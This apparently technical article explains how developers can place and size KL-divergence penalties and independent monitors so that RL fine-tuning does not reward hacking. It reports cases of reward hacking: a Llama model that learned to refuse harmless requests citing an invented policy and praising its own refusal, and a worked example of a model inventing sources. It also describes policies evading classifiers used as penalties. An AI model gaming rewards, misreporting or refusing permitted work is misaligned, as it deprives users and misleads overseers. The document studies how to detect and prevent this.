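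The argument that the penalty preserves fluency follows from the form of the optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about what text should look like and the reward as evidence that updates it. Text that is very improbable under the reference model needs a large reward to become common. If a string of gibberish is $10^{20}$ times less likely than an ordinary answer, it needs 4.6 more reward to become equally likely at β = 0.1, but only 0.046 more at β = 0.001, so a very weak penalty offers little protection against gibberish.

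The experiments are consistent with this. When Ackermann and colleagues trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model against the judge without regularization, it filled its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags. Hacking was much less severe with a KL penalty. This was an informal observation, and the accuracy figures don't measure fluency directly.

Reward hacking can also produce fluent text. In their main experiments, which had no KL penalty, Liu and colleagues trained the same Llama model with a judge that reasons before scoring. The Llama model learned to refuse harmless requests in readable English, cite an invented policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. These responses earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers used as their standard of quality.

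## How can a developer test and choose the place of measurement?

Before training, a developer can build a policy that shows a behaviour they are worried about and compare the extra reward it earns with the penalty it incurs. If the extra reward is larger, the training objective favours the behaviour. This test covers only behaviour that someone thought of in advance, so the developer also needs checks for unexpected changes.

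### The price test

A divergence compares distributions, so the test needs a whole policy, not just a few bad examples. The reference model might give one handwritten example a probability of $e^{-300}$, but the divergence needed to produce the behaviour is far less than 300 nats, because the trained policy could use any other wording. The simplest way to get a policy is to prompt the reference model with an instruction to show the behaviour. The developer samples responses from the instructed model and computes their log-probabilities with and without the instruction. The average difference estimates the KL divergence between the instructed model and the plain one. If the model refuses, the developer can fine-tune a copy on handwritten examples instead. For a penalty on finished images, it may be enough to run the reference model's images through a filter that adds the unwanted texture.

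The developer then applies the planned run's reward and penalty code to these samples, including any rescaling of rewards. The break-even coefficient is the gain in reward divided by the measured divergence. With any smaller coefficient, the behaviour gains more in reward than it loses to the penalty.

The numbers in this example are invented but realistic. A chat model cites a made-up source in 1 of every 1,000 responses. The reward model can't look sources up, and it scores these responses 1.2 points higher than others. When instructed to invent sources, the chat model does so 90% of the time, which raises the average reward by 1.08. The summed log ratios average 14 nats, so the penalty at the planned β of 0.05 is 0.70, which is less than the reward gain. The break-even coefficient, at which the penalty would equal the gain, is 0.077.

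The instructed model may also have changed its tone or length, so a model could invent sources with less divergence than was measured. By the two-outcome formula, raising the frequency of invented sources from 0.1% to 90% takes at least 5.89 nats, which puts the break-even coefficient at 0.18. A developer who wants to be sure that the penalty outweighs the reward gain at that frequency has to calculate the coefficient from this minimum.

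The same procedure gives a price for a change the developer wants, such as clearer explanations. Suppose these raise the reward by 0.9. The table compares three places to measure, again with invented divergences:

| Measured on | Made-up sources (nats) | Break-even coefficient | Clearer explanations (nats) | Break-even coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, summed | 5.89 | 0.18 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
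| Tokens, averaged over 400 | 0.0147 | 73 | 0.0075 | 120 |
| Features for topic and tone | 0.02 | 54 | 1.5 | 0.60 |

With a useful coefficient, made-up sources lose more to the penalty than they gain in reward, while clearer explanations still gain more than they lose. For the summed penalty, useful values are between 0.18 and 0.30. Averaging the penalty instead of summing it multiplies both limits by 400, as long as responses stay the same length. No coefficient works for the feature penalty, because one high enough to deter made-up sources is 90 times the one at which the penalty cancels the gain from clearer explanations. A larger coefficient would fix the planned token penalty, which is too weak, but the feature penalty is measured in the wrong place.

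A coefficient in the useful range doesn't stop the model from inventing sources, because the break-even point only compares doing so in 90% of responses with doing so at the original frequency. If all other responses earn the same reward, the optimal policy at β = 0.25 still invents sources in 11% of responses. Reducing that to 1% requires a β of 0.52, which would also rule out the clearer explanations. In this example, the developer would do better to repair the reward model.

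### How many samples a rare behaviour takes

The lowest possible penalty for a behaviour depends on how often the reference model shows it, and a small sample can easily miss the behaviour entirely. If it appears in 1 in 1,000 responses, the probability that $N$ independent responses contain no example is $0.999^N$, which is about 37% for 1,000 responses.

| Goal, for a behaviour with frequency 1 in 1,000 | Responses needed |
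|---|---|
| See it at least once, with 95% probability | 2,995 |
| See it at least once, with 99% probability | 4,603 |
| Estimate its frequency to within half its value, with 95% confidence | about 15,400 |
| Detect a doubling to 2 in 1,000, with 80% probability at the 5% significance level | about 23,500 from each model |

If the developer finds no cases in 3,000 responses, the behaviour's frequency is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A rarer behaviour requires a larger divergence, so the developer can use 5.89 nats as a cautious low estimate.

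The responses should answer different prompts. If the behaviour always occurs on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others, the developer needs about 3,000 prompts, however many responses each one gets. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary responses gives about 30 false alarms in 3,000 responses, against 3 real cases, so someone has to read what it flags.

### Training a classifier to tell the models apart

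A developer can use a classifier to look for differences between two models without specifying those differences first. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The developer labels one model's samples 0 and the other's 1, shuffles them, and holds some back. The developer then trains a classifier on the rest and measures its accuracy on the held-out samples. If the two distributions are identical, accuracy stays near 50%. With 1,000 held-out samples, accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

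The classifier's score also gives an estimate of the divergence. Let $c(x)$ be the probability it assigns to $x$ having come from the policy. With equal numbers of samples from each model, an ideal classifier satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} = \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{c(x_i)}{1-c(x_i)}$$

where the sum runs over held-out samples from the policy. *Systematic Evaluation of Generative Machine Learning Capability to Simulate Distributions of Observables* (2023), a paper on particle physics, derives the ratio from Bayes' rule. With unequal numbers, the ratio also needs a known constant factor, as *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) notes. For the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the ideal scores are 0.643 for heads and 0.167 for tails, and the formula returns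 the familiar 0.368 nats. The occupancy discriminator for control policies relies on the same ratio.

This method needs only samples, so it works on finished images or the files an agent leaves behind, whose probabilities nobody can compute. But the classifier's overall accuracy barely changes when the new behaviour is rare. If the policy does something new in 1 of 1,000 responses and is otherwise unchanged, even the best possible classifier reaches only 50.05% accuracy. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 6.2 million test samples, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula. A developer may find the behaviour much sooner by reading the responses that the classifier scores highest.

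The number of samples also limits how large a KL the developer can certify. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can guarantee a lower bound on KL above $\ln N$ from $N$ samples of the reference. This is because a fraction $1/N$ of the reference's outputs might come from the policy's distribution. The true KL would then be at most $\ln N$, but $N$ samples would have at least a one-in-four chance of containing none of those outputs. Ten thousand samples can therefore certify at most 9.2 nats, and certifying 20 would take about 485 million. The sum of log ratios on text avoids this limit because the developer can look up both models' probabilities.

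A classifier's high accuracy in telling two models apart doesn't imply that the difference is harmful. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that told the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from the instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy. When they compared different model families, shuffling the words barely lowered accuracy, so word choice carried much of the signal. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased the text, so paraphrasing doesn't reliably remove a model's style. Accuracy levelled off at about 10,000 training samples.

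*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes the difference between two models in words instead of giving a score. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses to related prompts and proposes how the two models differ. A second language model then scores responses to new prompts by how well they fit the description, without being told which model wrote them, and a statistical test discards descriptions that the scores don't support. When the researchers gave a model one of 36 hidden personas, the method identified the persona in every run, though only 65% of the individual prompt groups revealed it. The method is unsuited to rare behaviour, since 20 responses have a 2% chance of including something that happens once in a thousand responses.

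### Breaking the divergence down

For text, a developer can report the divergence separately for the opening, the reasoning, the tool calls and the final answer, because a total can hide where a change happened. The developer can also report the highest values at single tokens, because an average can hide large changes. These values can rise even while most tokens change less. *Sparse but Critical* compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different limits on how far an update could raise a token's probability. The stricter limit left more tokens unchanged, but the largest divergences were larger.

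Results from LLM agents show why a developer needs to measure totals. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, measured how improbable actions in a computer terminal were under the untrained model. The trained model's actions averaged 12.20 nats, slightly more than the 10.25 for the untrained model's own. Over whole successful trajectories, the log ratio between the two models reached about 228 nats for the trained model. That total includes reasoning text as well as actions, so it isn't just the sum of the small differences between actions.

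The corresponding total for the untrained model's successful trajectories was 26, which is implausible. If those samples came from the model's full distribution, an average of 26 would require the trained model to succeed about 200 billion times as often as the untrained one. Altered sampling settings could explain the 26 and could also have inflated the 228. A developer can catch such errors by averaging the log ratio over all the reference model's samples, successful or not. The average should be zero or negative.

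For image and video models, it is useful to break the divergence down by noise level. In the earlier Gaussian example, with the correct time weight, noise levels below 0.1 account for 55% of the divergence from film grain and about 1% of the divergence from sky brightness. The breakdown can't show whether later sampling steps cancel a change, so a developer still has to compare finished images.

### A less noisy estimate

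Most training logs estimate KL from the tokens that the policy happened to sample. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, replace each sampled log ratio with the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at that position:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid y^{(m)}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid y^{(m)}_{<t})\big)$$

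Here $M$ is the number of sampled responses. Statisticians call this step Rao–Blackwellization. It averages out the randomness of each token given the text before it, so the expected value stays the same and the variance can't increase. The estimate is also never negative. For the coin, the sampled log ratio is either 0.59 or −1.61, while the exact calculation gives 0.368 every time.

Amini and colleagues tested the new method on a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation of the KL estimate fell from 0.16 to 0.11 nats around a mean of 6.76, so the same precision takes about half as many samples. The $k_3$ estimate, computed on whole responses, had a standard deviation of 2.54. They also trained 18 models with each gradient estimate, using penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward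 and KL, 76% were trained with the new method.

The exact calculation detects a shift towards a rare opening even when the sampled response opens normally, but it can't detect changes in what follows that opening until the policy samples the opening. It also takes more memory. Differentiating the exact calculation gives only the token-level gradient, but Amini and colleagues' gradient formula adds the missing term.

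Measures that take less compute can still detect a high divergence. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) discards responses when the policy has moved too far from the version that generated them, using only the sampled tokens to measure the change. A high value proves that the full divergence is high, but a low value proves little because probability may have moved among tokens that were not sampled.

Before using a new penalty on a large model, a developer can check its gradients on a tiny model where exact formulas exist. Shah and colleagues ran this check on a model of binary sequences, using 200 trials of 1,000 sequences. The check can reveal errors in the training code, which a more precise estimate doesn't correct.

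### Measuring the run somewhere else

A developer can also monitor the run in a space that the penalty doesn't use. For text, they could track the frequency of refusals or the share of outliers by Mahalanobis distance. A simple count can also help. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, the number of different final answers per batch fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed. For images, they can use an encoder that played no part in training.

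If the penalty stays flat while the second measure climbs, the penalty may be missing something, and the developer should inspect samples to see whether the change is harmful. If both stay flat, that is only weak evidence that the penalty is missing nothing, because both spaces may ignore the same change. *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) takes a low and stable KL as evidence that training is well constrained. That inference needs a second measurement, since the video models whose noise textures spread also had a stable KL.

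### Choices by setting

Developers usually measure divergence where it is convenient. For image and video models, *Flow-DPPO* (2026) sums the divergences over the denoising steps, and *JKO-GRPO* (2026) does the same for robot actions. For a model that reasons over several turns, *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) averages the token divergence over everything the assistant writes.

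| Setting | Usual measurement | What it hides | Better choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn text | $k_3$ in the loss, token by token | Divergence that a token causes later; rare behaviour becoming common | Summed $k_1$ in the reward, added after any normalization | Noisier updates |
| Long reasoning | Average per token, with a small β or none | A few decisive tokens | Total per response, with a breakdown by segment and the largest single-token values | Harmless drift can dominate the total; someone has to define the segments |
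| Agents with tools | Average over the assistant's tokens | Rare actions with lasting effects | Total per trajectory, plus a classifier on the final files or database | Thousands of trajectories; a new classifier for each run |
| Diffusion models | Squared velocity difference with a convenient weight | Fine detail; lost variety, if measured on re-noised samples | The KL weight along the sampling path, plus a distance between finished samples | Noisy estimates near the clean sample; a second coefficient |
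| Feature-based penalties | Distance from the reference average | Whatever the encoder ignores; lost variety | KL between feature distributions, plus a weak penalty on full outputs | Density estimation; some penalty on harmless rewording |

These choices address what each measurement hides, but they don't determine the coefficient's size, which depends on the reward and therefore on the result of the price test.

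### A second penalty or a larger coefficient

If testing finds a useful range of coefficients above the current value, raising the coefficient is the simpler remedy. If there is no such range because the penalty barely increases when the feared behaviour appears, adding a second penalty in another space is better.

In the example of made-up sources, the developer could label each response by whether a search finds its sources. The KL divergence on that label is 5.89 nats for the feared change and zero for clearer explanations, provided the explanations don't affect how often the model invents sources. A penalty coefficient of 0.52 would hold made-up sources to 1% without discouraging clearer explanations. If the label is reliable, though, deducting points for made-up sources is simpler and can push them below their original frequency. A KL penalty on a label makes more sense when the behaviour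 is sometimes right, such as refusing a request, and the developer wants to keep its original frequency. With either method, the policy may learn to produce responses that get the wrong label.

Automatically tuning the penalty coefficient β can make a badly placed penalty worse. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes a controller from the first paper to apply RLHF to language models. At each update, it raises β if the measured KL is above a target and lowers β if the KL is below it, by up to 2% either way. If the measurement hides most of what the reward changes, the measured KL stays well below the target and the controller halves β about every 34 updates.

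### When the penalty stops being a test

Once a measure is part of the objective, training lowers it in whatever way is easiest, which may leave the damage in place. A low value is then weaker evidence that the policy is undamaged than the same value on a measure that training never used. Similarly, once majority voting rewarded agreement between answers, agreement was no longer good evidence that the answers were right.

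Selecting runs by a measure also makes it less independent, though more slowly than training on it does. If a developer picks the best of 20 equally good runs by a noisy score, the winner's score will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean by luck alone. The developer should therefore keep at least one measurement out of training, tuning and the choice of checkpoint. The developer can also train a new classifier on fresh samples after each run, because the policy may have learned to evade an old one used as a penalty. Likewise, a penalty coefficient chosen to deter made-up sources should be tested on some other behaviour.
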